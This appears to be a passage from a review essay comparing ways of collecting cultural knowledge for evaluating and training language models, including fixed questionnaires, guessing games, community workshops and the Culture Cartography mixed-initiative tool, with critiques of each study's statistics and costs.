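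2. An AI helper turns this into a question with four options, which the author edits.
3. A model tries to answer. The author can then revise the question to make it harder, using suggestions such as negating it.
4. Five people from the country answer the finished question and may select several options. The researchers keep it if at least four of them agree on an answer.

The author chooses the subject, and the AI helps with the wording. In mixed-initiative annotation, by contrast, the annotator and the model both propose questions.

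Contributors wrote more than 3,600 questions about 45 countries and regions. The researchers removed those not about a particular place, which left just over 3,000. Of these, 1,696 passed the vote. In *CulturalTeaming* (2024), an earlier version of the project, 45 people produced 252 usable questions in one-hour sessions, or five to six each on average.

Without a fixed list of topics, authors from different countries wrote about different things. Food accounted for 39% of the 36 Italian questions, and religion for 24% of the 42 Israeli ones. This may reflect what matters to people in each country, but with so few questions, a few authors could have changed the shares.

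Trying to make a model fail can also distort the questions. "Which of these do Singaporeans not use to reserve a seat?" is harder than the original but tests no more knowledge about Singapore. If the aim is to find knowledge that the model lacks, authors should respond to a correct answer by asking about a less familiar custom, and keep the wording simple.

The vote is a bigger problem for local knowledge. People living in England often could not answer questions about Welsh customs, so those questions failed. Chiu and colleagues noticed this and sent the questions to people in Wales. But for most other countries, the recruitment website did not let them select people by region or ethnic group. A panel of five Indonesians would probably have rejected a question about *beseprah* simply because none of them was Kutai.

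### Rules against tourist clichés

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) blame many of these problems on generic questions. If researchers ask what young Spaniards usually drink in a nightclub, there are many true answers, and the easiest one to give is a cliché. They also point out that BLEnD's templates produced a question about what Chinese people eat at Thanksgiving.

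They wrote 15 rules for authors, with examples about Portugal. These are some of the most important:

| Rule | Rejected question | Accepted question |
|---|---|---|
| Only one possible answer | What is the main public transport in large cities? | In what year was the republican revolution? |
| A single item, not a list | What are our main tourist attractions? | What is the capital of stone soup? |
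| Anyone who grew up and went to school in the country knows it | Who founded a particular newspaper? | Who was the first king? |
| No mention of the country, and no proper names | Which Portuguese city is the "Venice of Portugal"? | In what year was the republican revolution? |
| Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models get it wrong | Which athlete was the "black panther"? | When were the first parliamentary elections after the dictatorship? |

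Nine students between 19 and 25 wrote 327 questions under these rules. For comparison, the researchers adapted 232 questions from BLEnD to Portugal. They then tested two models that had received extra training for European Portuguese, both called Gervásio, alongside the general Llama models from which Gervásio's developers had built them. Each model answered once without help and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. The scores are percentages:

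| Model | New questions | New questions, with instruction | BLEnD questions | BLEnD questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
| Llama 70B | 25.7 | 63.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 40.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |

Branco and colleagues conclude that their questions are better at distinguishing models specialised in a culture from general ones. The support comes from only the larger pair of models, in which the specialised one led by 14.1 points on the new questions and 1.7 on the other questions. In the smaller pair, the leads were 1.5 and 1.3 points, and 1.5 points is five questions out of 327.

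Once the researchers told the models to assume a Portuguese context, both Llama models did slightly better on the new questions than the specialised models. Gervásio 70B's advantage without that instruction seems to come from assuming that a question in Portuguese is about Portugal, not from knowing more about the country. That assumption is useful in a chatbot, but it is not knowledge that annotators need to supply. A project looking for gaps in models' knowledge should therefore name the country or group, despite the rule against doing so.

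The other rules keep out clichés, but many of the accepted questions can be answered from a school history book. The requirement that everyone educated in the country should know the answer would also exclude most regional customs. The single-answer rule is worth keeping if authors can put the circumstances into the question. For example, "Who eats first?" has many answers, but "Who eats first when the Sultan attends the meal in Tenggarong?" should have one.

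### Guessing games

People often find it hard to list what is distinctive about their own culture because it seems ordinary to them. In *DOSA*, Seth, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) tried to get round this with a game. They first surveyed people in 18 Indian states. Each person named five things that were important to the state's culture and that a reasonable number of people there would know, such as dishes, crafts, rituals or landmarks. This produced 267 items.

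They then recruited six other people from each state to play a version of the party game Taboo in pairs. One player described an item from the survey in up to five simple sentences, without using synonyms for it. The other had two guesses and could not ask questions. The players then swapped roles. The researchers asked for clues that most people from the state would recognise and that set the item apart from similar things.

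The guess is a quick check on the description. If one Kutai player says that people sit along both sides of a cloth in the street and the other immediately says "*beseprah*", the clue describes something they both know. If the second player guesses another meal, the description needs more detail. Players could also say what an item is not, which helps to separate a local custom from a similar, better-known one. In the researchers' tests, models confused Teej, a festival at which women in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh fast for their husbands, with Karwa Chauth, a similar Punjabi festival that often appears in Bollywood films.

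After the game, the researchers asked each pair what else belonged on the list. The players added 348 items, more than the whole survey had produced. They said many of the survey's items were popular across India, and one player said the game had brought back things that are "very implicit to us". The models then available identified far fewer of the new items than of the original ones.

Seth and colleagues credit the game with prompting these memories, but a simpler explanation is that the players had already seen the obvious items, so anything they added to the list was bound to be less famous. They were also different people from those who took the survey, and they were talking in pairs. The researchers could have separated these effects by showing some pairs the survey list without having them play. The results also varied widely, from 56 new items in Assam to none in Delhi.

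Each player received a 500-rupee voucher for 60 to 90 minutes. The vouchers for all 108 players cost 54,000 rupees, or about 155 rupees (just under $2) per new item, not counting the cost of the researchers, who sat in on the games to enforce the rules. Both the survey and the game were in English, so they excluded many of the people who know the most about village life.

### Workshops

In the Atlanta project by Gao and colleagues, participants had the most influence over which topics came up. The researchers held three workshops at a local university with 24 residents aged 18 to 55. They projected a satellite image of the neighbourhood onto a table covered in paper. Participants first traced the image and marked places that mattered to them, an easy task that gave everyone something to talk about.

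The facilitators told participants that they were the experts on the neighbourhood, and kept their own role small. They began with favourite places and left problems for later. They asked for stories instead of opinions. For example, they asked participants to describe their last visit to the area rather than asking "How's the public transit in the area?" Participants added to each other's stories and sometimes challenged them.

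The researchers transcribed the recordings word for word, used software to split them into separate stories, called narrative units, and checked the divisions with community members. For each unit, the researchers then filled in a form with ten fields, including the place and any factual claims. Finally, members confirmed the unit's meaning and their consent.

In one of the stories, a participant walked home from a festival in the rain, for almost an hour in muddy boots, along a route without proper pavements. The last column below shows how a team might fill in the form for it:

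| Field | What it holds | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| narrative_id | A unique identifier | Story 14 |
| author_pseudonym | A lasting false name for the speaker | Resident 7 |
| timestamp | When the event happened or the story came in | The evening of the festival |
| geocode | A point, line or area on the map | The route home from the park |
| narrative_text | The full, unaltered story | The speaker's own words |
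| embedded_claims | Specific factual statements in the story | The route lacks proper pavements |
| media_links | Photos, recordings or documents | A photo of the route |
| verification_status | Unverified, community-verified, disputed or retracted | Community-verified |
| community_flags | Tags that members add | Walking, festival |
| relationships | Links to other stories | A neighbour's story about the same road |

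The form keeps the whole story next to the claim, which matters because a claim can easily lose its meaning on its own. Another participant said people believe nobody can go downtown after 8pm, but thought the area was "not that bad". Software that extracted only "you can't go downtown after 8pm" would record the opposite of the speaker's view. The detail also creates a privacy problem, because a line on the map showing someone's walk home reveals where they live, even if the form gives them a pseudonym.

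Gao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that such stories are needed. The first comes from LocalBench, their benchmark of 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Two trained judges sorted 1,000 wrong answers from models by cause. Missing facts accounted for 31.8%, cultural misunderstandings for 23.4%, confusion between places for 12.4% and outdated information for 9.1%. The researchers consider these errors, 76.7% of the total, mainly fixable with local stories and better sources. Elsewhere in the paper they put knowledge gaps at 67.3% and outdated information at 15.8%, without explaining the difference.

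These figures show that models make many mistakes about local places, but they show less about how to fix those mistakes. Many questions in LocalBench come from official statistics or local news, and a story about a muddy walk would not help a model give a county's median income.

The second piece of evidence is a small test of GPT-5 on 20 factual questions, which the researchers chose based on the workshops. A community member and a researcher graded the answers. The researchers report that four were fully correct, 12 were partly correct or vague, and three were wrong, which adds up to 19, not 20. One question may have been dropped, since the graders' reported agreement of 84.2% matches 16 out of 19. Either way, only about a fifth of GPT-5's answers were fully correct.

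For most of the others, the stories contained the missing facts, which is unsurprising because the questions came from the workshops. The researchers therefore expect GPT-5 to improve once it receives the stories, but they did not test this by giving it the relevant stories and asking the same questions again. It would probably do better, as models did when they received passages from Indonesian journals, but the size of the gain is unknown.

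Workshops have social risks too. Gao and colleagues warn that stories may come mostly from people with time, access or institutional support. Dissenters may also keep quiet in front of a local official, so holding separate sessions for dissenters, elders and young people would help.

### Rewriting a poor question

The wording of a question partly determines whether people repeat what they have read or describe what they have lived through. The replies in this table are invented, but they show how the answers might change:

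| Question | Likely reply |
|---|---|
| What do Indonesians do at communal meals? | "They pray and share rice." |
| What does *beseprah* mean to the Kutai? | "Togetherness and equality." |
| Who eats first at a *beseprah*? | "The elders." |
| Think of the last *beseprah* you went to. Who started eating, how did everyone else know they could begin, and did anyone get it wrong? | "My uncle's friend, because he was the oldest guest. My cousin reached for the fish and my aunt held his wrist." |

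The first question is so broad that the answer could come from a guidebook. The second names the custom but asks for its official meaning, which the district government could supply. The third elicits a real rule but not the circumstances in which it applies. The last question asks about a particular meal, so the reply describes how people enforce the rule and what happens when a child breaks it.

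One family's meal could still be unusual, so the annotator should turn the story into a question for other members that specifies the place, the occasion and the people: "At a *beseprah* in Tenggarong, the food is on the cloth but the oldest guest has not started. What should a hungry ten-year-old do, and what happens if he starts anyway?" If members who have not seen the first answer say much the same, the project can record a norm. If they disagree, asking each about the last meal they attended may reveal why.

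Asking for a story takes longer and isn't always worth it. A direct question is enough for a simple fact, such as the colour of the cloth.

### Whether questions and answers reduce culture to trivia

Most of these methods produce a list of facts, but Zhou and colleagues argue that culture is not such a list. When people discuss a culture, they report their ideas about it, which can outlast the way of life that produced them. People may still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. Datasets of such descriptions therefore contain stereotypes and omit whatever people do without commenting on it.

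Short entries also leave out how people use such associations. In one example, Asian American high school students put on a foreign accent both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock people when with friends.

Zhou and colleagues criticize datasets extracted from existing text for stereotyping, but questionnaires can have the same problem. The question "What do Kutai people do at a harvest?" also elicits a generalization about the Kutai, though from someone better placed to make one.

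One reply comes from Zhou and colleagues themselves, who suggest that much of this work should aim at localisation, which means adapting a particular product for a particular group of users. For example, a shopping assistant with a correct list of a religion's food rules can avoid buying forbidden food without understanding the religion, and annotators can write that list.

The way people ask also matters. Branco and colleagues would blame the generic wording of many questions, not the question-and-answer format itself. Players in DOSA brought up things they normally took for granted, which suggests that asking can reach some knowledge that people rarely discuss. The narrative units from Atlanta go further because they keep the speaker's words and can link a story to one that disputes it.

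These replies justify collecting facts and norms, but they don't show that a model with a high score on such questions understands the culture. Customs also change, so a project should date its entries and keep the stories behind them.

### Cost, depth and ease of checking

The studies report their costs in different ways, and none of them tried several methods with the same people, so this comparison is rough:

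| Method | Cost | Depth | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, as in BLEnD | Low per answer, since many groups share one set of questions | Low: common habits, on the researchers' topics | High: people answer the same question, so reviewers can count votes |
| Templates with gaps, as in Macaron | 90 cents a question, plus checkers at $8 an hour | Medium: local content in a fixed frame | High: other members answer the question |
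| Questions by annotators, as in CulturalBench | About an hour of an author's time for five or six, plus five checkers | Medium to high, depending on the author | Medium: checkers must come from the right region or group |
| Guessing game, as in DOSA | About 155 rupees per new item, plus a researcher's time | Medium: good for names and descriptions, weaker for rules | Medium: the partner checks each description at once, but two people may share a mistake |
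| Workshop, as in Atlanta | High: facilitators, transcription and a second round with members | High: stories, reasons and disagreements | Low: each story is different, and members have to review it |

Researchers can combine the methods so that each makes up for another's weakness. For the Kutai, they could begin with a two-hour workshop for eight people to learn which customs matter and how people talk about them. Two or three participants could turn the stories from the workshop into 40 questions, and 30 other members of the community could answer these in a questionnaire. At $20 an hour and a minute per question, the workshop would cost $320 in pay and the questionnaire $400. Researchers' time would cost more, especially for transcription, but the questions would come from the Kutai and the researchers would know how many of the 30 people gave each answer.

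## Asking people with the model's help: the Culture Cartography study

A questionnaire covers only the topics researchers chose, while people who write their own questions may write about customs a model can already describe. Mixed-initiative annotation tries to avoid both problems by having the annotator and a model propose and edit questions and answers together. The annotator sees what the model can already answer and can change the subject if its questions have little to do with her life.

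Ziems and colleagues call their version of this Culture Cartography, and built a web tool for it called Culture Explorer. The same 28 people in Nigeria and Indonesia used the tool and also answered fixed questions, which makes the study unusually useful for comparing the two ways of asking.

### How Culture Explorer works

The tool displays questions and answers as a branching tree, which the annotator builds in steps:

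1. The tool opens with a seed topic, such as gifts or weddings, which the annotator can change.
2. The model proposes up to five questions about the topic, each beginning with the word "List".
3. The annotator edits, deletes or regenerates these questions, or adds her own, and marks at least three as interesting.
4. The model proposes up to five answers to a question, and the tool highlights those the model is unsure of.
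5. The annotator corrects or deletes answers, scores them from 0 (bad or incorrect) to 3 (impossible to improve), and writes new ones.
6. She can open any answer to get further questions about it.

The tool generates its next suggestions from her wording, so her edits steer the model without retraining it. She also has to choose which branches to follow, since three full rounds of five questions with five answers each would end in 15,625 answers (25³).

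The tool marks an answer in red if the model's confidence in it is 0.4 or less. To measure confidence, the tool prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, allows only "True" or "False" as a reply, and uses the probability of "True". Annotators are told in the training video to start with the red answers.

This is an easy way to find answers that may be wrong, but it cannot show what the model left out. A model could correctly name five communal meals, with high confidence in each, and still omit *beseprah*. It can also be confident in a wrong answer. Ziems and colleagues do not report how often the highlighted answers were wrong, so it is unclear how much the highlighting helped.

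The tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already weaker than the models tested. Ziems and colleagues see this as evidence that the method does not depend on the latest models. That is reasonable, but a weak model's uncertainty is a poor guide to what a strong one lacks. A project would do better to run the tool on the model it aims to improve.

Annotators earned $20 an hour plus bonuses based on edit distance, the number of characters they added, removed or replaced. The bonuses were meant to reward new knowledge, but edit distance measures the length of the edit. Correcting "Guests should eat before the elders" by inserting "not" and a space adds only four characters, while appending ", which is a cherished tradition in our community" adds 49 characters and almost no information. Random audits and personal feedback probably discouraged padding.

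### One branch, from Christmas to Idul Fitri

In the study's main example, the annotator changes a question about Christmas gifts to one about Idul Fitri gifts and also replaces "Indonesian" with "Javanese". The second change matters because the tool's own prompts refer only to "Indonesian culture" or "Nigerian culture", so the questions in the tree stay at the national level unless annotators name a narrower group.

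The model then suggests envelopes of money for children (*salam tempel*) and hampers of food. The published example ends there, before the annotator adds anything. She might next open *salam tempel* and ask at what age a child stops receiving money and starts giving it. If the model's answers were vague or wrong, she could write the Javanese rule herself.

Going deeper does not always lead to local knowledge. Another branch starts with changes in Indonesian gift-giving and leads to *hantaran*, the gift parcels at weddings, and then to the question of why families hire professionals to prepare them. The model's answers, that professionals save time, present the gifts expertly and guarantee quality, would apply equally to a florist in the United States. An annotator who followed this branch would have to bring it back to Indonesian customs.

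The seed topics also came largely from a model. Ziems and colleagues started with the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of "human universals", had the tool generate a tree for each, and grouped the answers across eight countries to find new topics, including family dynamics, sporting events and national identity. Annotators could replace a seed, but they still saw it first.

### Three sets of answers

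The study compared three sets of answers. For two of them, Ziems and colleagues used the tool to generate a fixed list of questions and kept those about norms of behaviour.

| Set | How it was made | Nigeria | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | The model answered the fixed questions, annotators scored its answers, and researchers kept the better ones | 1,913 answers scored | 3,412 answers scored |
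| Fixed-question annotation | Annotators read the model's top four answers to each fixed question, then added up to four of their own | 944 answers | 1,081 answers |
| Culture Cartography | Annotators used the tool freely, and researchers kept the answers they wrote from scratch | 521 answers | 586 answers |

The model's own answers were fairly good. They averaged 2.6 out of 3 in Nigeria and 2.5 in Indonesia, and annotators judged fewer than 10% completely wrong. Agreement between the scorers was moderate.

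The fixed-question task is a strong comparison because its annotators also knew what the model had said and tried to add something new, but they could not change the question. However, the fixed questions covered only norms of behaviour, while people using the tool could write about any topic, so some of the difference in results may come from the topics rather than the way of asking.

### Measuring what a model can produce

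To test whether a model already had the annotators' answers, Ziems and colleagues asked it each question and told it to list ten examples without explanation. They then repeatedly asked for ten more. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, checked whether the list contained the same information as each of the annotators' answers. The score is Recall@K:

Recall@K = annotators' answers found among the model's first K answers ÷ all the annotators' answers

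Suppose annotators have given five answers to a question about Idul Fitri gifts. The model's first ten answers include two of them, and its first hundred include four. Recall@10 is then 2/5, or 0.4, and Recall@100 is 4/5, or 0.8. The other 96 answers do not lower Recall@100, even if the model invented them.

Ziems and colleagues set K at 100 because scores on the synthetic data had stopped rising by that point. Allowing 100 answers gives the model ample opportunity to produce the knowledge it has. It also makes the scores overstate what a user would experience, since few people ask a chatbot for that many answers and read most of them.

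### What the models missed

All seven models did worse on the Culture Cartography answers than on the fixed-question answers, except for Mixtral in Nigeria, where the scores were equal. These are the scores for Recall@100:

| Model | Indonesia, synthetic | Indonesia, fixed | Indonesia, Cartography | Nigeria, synthetic | Nigeria, fixed | Nigeria, Cartography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
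| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| o3-Mini | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Average recall was 11 points lower than for fixed questions in Indonesia and 7 points lower in Nigeria. The difference was statistically significant in both countries for R1, GPT-4o, Llama-4 and o3-Mini. The results are probably less certain than these tests indicate, because only nine people wrote the 521 Nigerian answers, and one person's answers are likely to resemble each other.

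The paper's introduction claims a larger effect, with models up to 42% less likely to know the new data than data from traditional annotation. That number fits the gap between Culture Cartography and the synthetic data, but the largest gap between Culture Cartography and fixed questions is 21 points, for Qwen2-72B in Indonesia.

A project that pays by the hour also needs to know how many gaps each method finds in an hour, which the study does not report. Annotators wrote nearly twice as many answers to fixed questions. Multiplying each number of answers by the share that R1 missed gives a rough count of the gaps:

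| Country | Gaps from fixed questions | Gaps from Culture Cartography |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1,081 × 0.09 ≈ 97 | 586 × 0.15 ≈ 88 |
| Nigeria | 944 × 0.08 ≈ 76 | 521 × 0.18 ≈ 94 |

Fixed questions therefore found slightly more gaps than the tool in Indonesia and fewer in Nigeria. The tool's advantage would be small if annotators spent equal time on each method, but large if the fixed questions took twice as long.

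Ziems and colleagues also sorted R1's missed answers by subject. GPT-4o summarised each in bullet points, software grouped similar points, and GPT-4o named the groups and decided which answers belonged to each. An answer could belong to several groups. In Nigeria, 79% of the missed answers concerned community engagement, 77% cultural preservation, 30% family roles and 9% funeral rituals. In Indonesia, the largest groups were cultural adaptations (49%) and "exclusive cultural practices" (44%).

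Ziems and colleagues conclude that the gaps concern the cohesion of families and communities rather than trivia. *Beseprah* is a good example, but most of the labels are too broad to be strong evidence, since almost any custom involves a community. The study also doesn't report the topics of the answers R1 got right. If 79% of those concerned community engagement too, R1 would have no special weakness there, and the figure would only describe what annotators chose to write about.

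The claim that the new answers are more salient has even less direct support. The training video told annotators that a good question concerns something "cherished or important to community members", but they were also looking for things the model did not know, which could lead them to obscure customs. Nobody asked other Javanese or Igbo people how much the answers mattered to them. A project could easily test this by mixing fifty answers from each method and having ten community members rate their importance without knowing which method produced them.

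### What a miss can mean

A model may fail to list an annotator's answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because the answer is wrong or describes the habits of one family. An invented custom would lower recall just as a real but rare one would. Researchers audited the annotators' work, but the study describes no check of the new answers by other members of the same group.

Differences in answer length could also lower the models' recall. The models had to give examples without explanation, while annotators earned more for longer answers. If an annotator writes that children receive new banknotes at Idul Fitri because the notes stand for a fresh start, and a model lists only "new banknotes for children", a strict judge might count this as a miss because the reason is absent. The study does not compare the lengths of the two sets of answers, so the bonuses may explain part of the gap.

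The judge made mistakes as well. One researcher made 75 of the same decisions without seeing the judge's, and the two agreed on 64, or 85%. All 75 concerned Nigerian answers, so the check doesn't measure how well the judge handled Indonesian. Working in Indonesian may also have hurt the models' performance, since Tonga and colleagues found that language models expressed cultural knowledge better in English, even about Indonesia.

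The study's test of GPT-4.5 suggests another explanation, that the questions were too broad. GPT-4.5 was the largest model available at the time, and Ziems and colleagues estimated that a full test would cost $9,900, so they used only 25 questions from each country, all ones on which GPT-4o had missed at least one answer. A researcher put these to GPT-4.5 by hand, adding details that narrowed the question without giving the answer away. For example, one missing answer was *Otu-Odu*, an initiation for Igbo women. The original question was about coming-of-age rituals, and the researcher specified initiation rituals for women in Igbo culture.

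GPT-4.5 produced the missing answer for 72% of the Indonesian questions and 48% of the Nigerian ones. Ziems and colleagues assumed that it would also get everything that GPT-4o had got, which gives an upper estimate of its recall:

upper estimate = GPT-4o's recall + (1 − GPT-4o's recall) × share of the misses that GPT-4.5 recovered

- Indonesia: 0.659 + 0.341 × 0.72 = 0.90
- Nigeria: 0.697 + 0.303 × 0.48 = 0.84

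Ziems and colleagues conclude from this that even a very large model would not know everything in the data. But in the same test, a better model with a narrower question could produce about half of the missing Nigerian answers and nearly three-quarters of the Indonesian ones. The test does not show whether the better model or the narrower question helped more, because nobody asked GPT-4o the narrower questions. If GPT-4o had named *Otu-Odu* when the question mentioned Igbo women, the remedy would be better questions rather than more annotation.

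### Whether the answers are on the web

Ziems and colleagues call their data "Google-proof", meaning that a model cannot easily find the answers by searching. They gave the same questions to a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. In Indonesia, its recall was 61.9%, compared with 65.9% without search, a difference that could be due to chance. In Nigeria, search lowered recall from 69.7% to 54.8%, a drop much too large to be due to chance. They suggest that search may steer a model toward the best-known customs, but they did not test this.

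The fall is evidence about how GPT-4o searched, not about what the web contains. Search engines work best when the user already knows the name of the thing. A search for "communal gatherings in Indonesia" will mostly find popular customs, while a search for "*beseprah*" finds that communal meal at once. Indonesian pages had described it since at least 2023. To estimate how much of the data is absent from the web, a project could have someone who reads the local language search for fifty of the answers by name.

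A custom that nobody can find online might not exist. In the training video, the narrator opens a series of the model's suggestions and reaches "Dutarikh", apparently a kind of embroidery among the Gayo people of Sumatra. The narrator reports finding very little about it on Google and encourages annotators to contribute there. Dutarikh could be a rare craft, but GPT-3.5 could also have made up the word, and an annotator who trusted the tool might then write a plausible description of it.

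Other tests have found that search helps a little. Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, tested models on practical situations from 51 countries and regions, such as choosing flowers for a Chinese festival. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 37.9% to 44.5%. *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) reports that search raised GPT-5's score on questions about videos from different cultures from 42.2 to 44.8. The benefit seems to depend on the type of test. Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, found that search improved scores on multiple-choice questions about national cultures, but people did not think the models' open-ended answers showed more familiarity with the culture.

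That result weakens another of the study's comparisons. GPT-4o with search scored 91.3% on the Indonesian part of BLEnD and 95.5% on the Nigerian part of CulturalBench, two earlier benchmarks. Ziems and colleagues contrast these scores with its low recall on their own data and conclude that search makes the older benchmarks easy. But GPT-4o only had to pick an answer from a list in those benchmarks, whereas it had to produce one in the recall test. They also don't report GPT-4o's benchmark scores without search, which might have been nearly as high.

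### Training models on the answers

Ziems and colleagues next tested whether the answers could improve a model. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, on either the fixed-question answers or the Culture Cartography answers. In some versions they added preference tuning, with annotators' answers marked as better than the model's. They then tested the models on BLEnD and CulturalBench. The table gives Llama's results, with the small CulturalBench sets as numbers of correct answers:

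| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | BLEnD, Nigeria | BLEnD, Indonesia | CulturalBench, Nigeria (of 22) | CulturalBench, Indonesia (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.5% | 11 | 12 |
| Fixed questions, fine-tuning | 55.8% | 68.7% | 13 | 14 |
| Fixed questions, with preference tuning | 59.3% | 73.2% | 11 | 17 |
| Culture Cartography, fine-tuning | 57.9% | 69.1% | 15 | 16 |
| Culture Cartography, with preference tuning | 62.5% | 73.6% | 14 | 17 |

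The study's best-known result is a gain of up to 19.2 percentage points, which comes from the Indonesian part of CulturalBench, where correct answers rose from 12 to 17. Training on the fixed-question answers also brought Llama to 17. For Nigeria, fine-tuning alone produced a gain of 18.2 points, or four questions, and adding preference tuning reduced the gain to three questions.

Ziems and colleagues report both gains as statistically significant, but their test is not well suited to so few questions. At best, the Indonesian gain of five means that training corrected five answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, all five would go the same way 1 time in 16, slightly more often than the usual significance limit of 1 in 20. For the four Nigerian questions, it would be 1 time in 8.

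BLEnD is much larger, with 16,400 test items for Nigeria and 18,500 for Indonesia. These items come from only 500 templates, so many must be versions of the same question, but the results are still far more reliable than those from CulturalBench. Culture Cartography raised Llama's score by about 7 points in Indonesia and 6.5 in Nigeria. Its lead over training on fixed questions was only 0.4 points in Indonesia, but 3.2 in Nigeria.

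The Nigerian result is the best evidence for the method, because Llama did better with less data. The Culture Cartography set had 521 answers and 262 preference pairs, compared with 944 answers and 757 pairs from fixed questions. In Indonesia, the Culture Cartography set had fewer answers but far more pairs (1,196 compared with 468), so its 0.4-point lead is even less impressive.

Some of Llama's improvement may have little to do with culture. Ziems and colleagues used the base version of the model, which has not been trained to answer questions as a chatbot does, and any set of questions and answers might have helped it do so. Training another copy on a thousand answers about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would show how much of the gain came from learning the question-and-answer format.

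Qwen2 7B started from higher scores and gained less. After preference tuning on the Culture Cartography answers, it got one more question right in each part of CulturalBench and gained 0.6 points on Nigerian BLEnD, but lost 1.1 points on Indonesian BLEnD. It still scored higher on all four tests than the version given the same training on fixed questions. There is little sign that a few hundred answers improve the scores of models that already do well on general tests of a country's culture. The answers might still help with the customs they describe, which neither benchmark was designed to test.

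### Whether suggestions influence the annotators

Seeing the model's answers helps annotators avoid repeating them, but it may also limit what they think of, because people tend to stay close to the first idea they see (anchoring). Someone who has just read about envelopes of money at Idul Fitri may write more about envelopes and forget the visit to her grandparents' graves. Ziems and colleagues recognise that annotators who rely too much on the suggestions may endorse dominant accounts of their culture. Their instructions therefore told annotators to be critical because they knew their culture better than AI does.

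*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from an experiment with 410 annotators. They read excerpts from conversations about vaccines and other community matters and chose labels for the themes. For the main set of excerpts, the majority choices of annotators who worked alone included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. Among other annotators, who could see the suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The suggestions did not save time, but they made people more confident.

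The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better than it was. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The same thing could have happened when annotators in Nigeria and Indonesia scored the model's answers, so the averages of 2.5 and 2.6 out of 3 may be too high. But Schroeder and colleagues hired people with no special knowledge of the communities in the excerpts, and someone describing her own wedding customs has better reason to disagree with a model.

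Even so, suggestions can change how people write about their own culture. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write short texts in English, some with GPT-4o completing their sentences. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, as in the Javanese example. Indian writers mostly ignored this. Five of the 36 who had suggestions wrote about Christmas, as did three of the 24 who didn't.

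Writing with AI changed the details people included more than the subjects they chose. An Indian participant writing without AI described biryani in the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. One writing with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". Accounts of Diwali similarly had less detail about worship and more about family gatherings and warmth. These are a few contrasting examples, but the measurements show the same pattern. Indian and American texts became more similar with AI, and the accuracy of a program that guessed the writer's country from the text fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. This is worrying for annotation because local detail is what the project is meant to collect.

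Full drafts have a stronger effect than completed sentences. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 175 Japanese and American employees write difficult emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote one email alone, one with a direct draft and one with an indirect, apologetic draft. On average, 87–95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and similar features per 100 words. Compared with emails written alone, Japanese emails had 3.7 fewer of these features with the direct draft, and American emails had 4.9 more with the apologetic draft. Drafts in the writer's usual style made little difference.

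This is almost automatic if people keep nine-tenths of whatever draft they receive, because an unfamiliar draft starts further from their own style. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts that contrasted strongly and analysed only people who had asked for both, so everyday effects are probably smaller. The lesson for a tool like Culture Explorer is that people find it hard to move away from a finished answer on the screen, even if they would have written something quite different.

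Not every study finds that AI makes writing more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI used a detectable amount of its text, but their essays did not become more similar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 100 people and found that nearly 70% more essays were neutral with heavy use of AI. Heavy users also felt more often that the writing was not in their own voice. But people chose how much to use AI, and those with weaker opinions may have used it more.

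Culture Explorer has some protection against copying because it pays annotators to change the text, and the final dataset contains only answers that they wrote from scratch. But the suggestions may still subtly influence which subjects annotators think of and how much detail they consider enough. The study cannot measure this effect because every annotator saw suggestions, including those with fixed questions, who read the model's answers first.

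The simplest precaution is to let annotators write their answers before they see the model's. They can then delete any answers the model also gave and add whatever its suggestions bring to mind. To measure the effect of the suggestions, a project could give each annotator twenty questions and hide the suggestions for ten, chosen at random. If the answers written without suggestions cover more subjects or contain more detail, the project should keep the suggestions hidden for longer.

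### Testing newer models

All the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published a retest of newer ones on the same answers. Other benchmarks don't show how many of the Nigerian and Indonesian answers a current model would miss. GPT-5 scored only 37.6% without search in the tests by Lin and colleagues, but they wrote the questions to be hard and removed any that all 15 of their model set-ups could answer.

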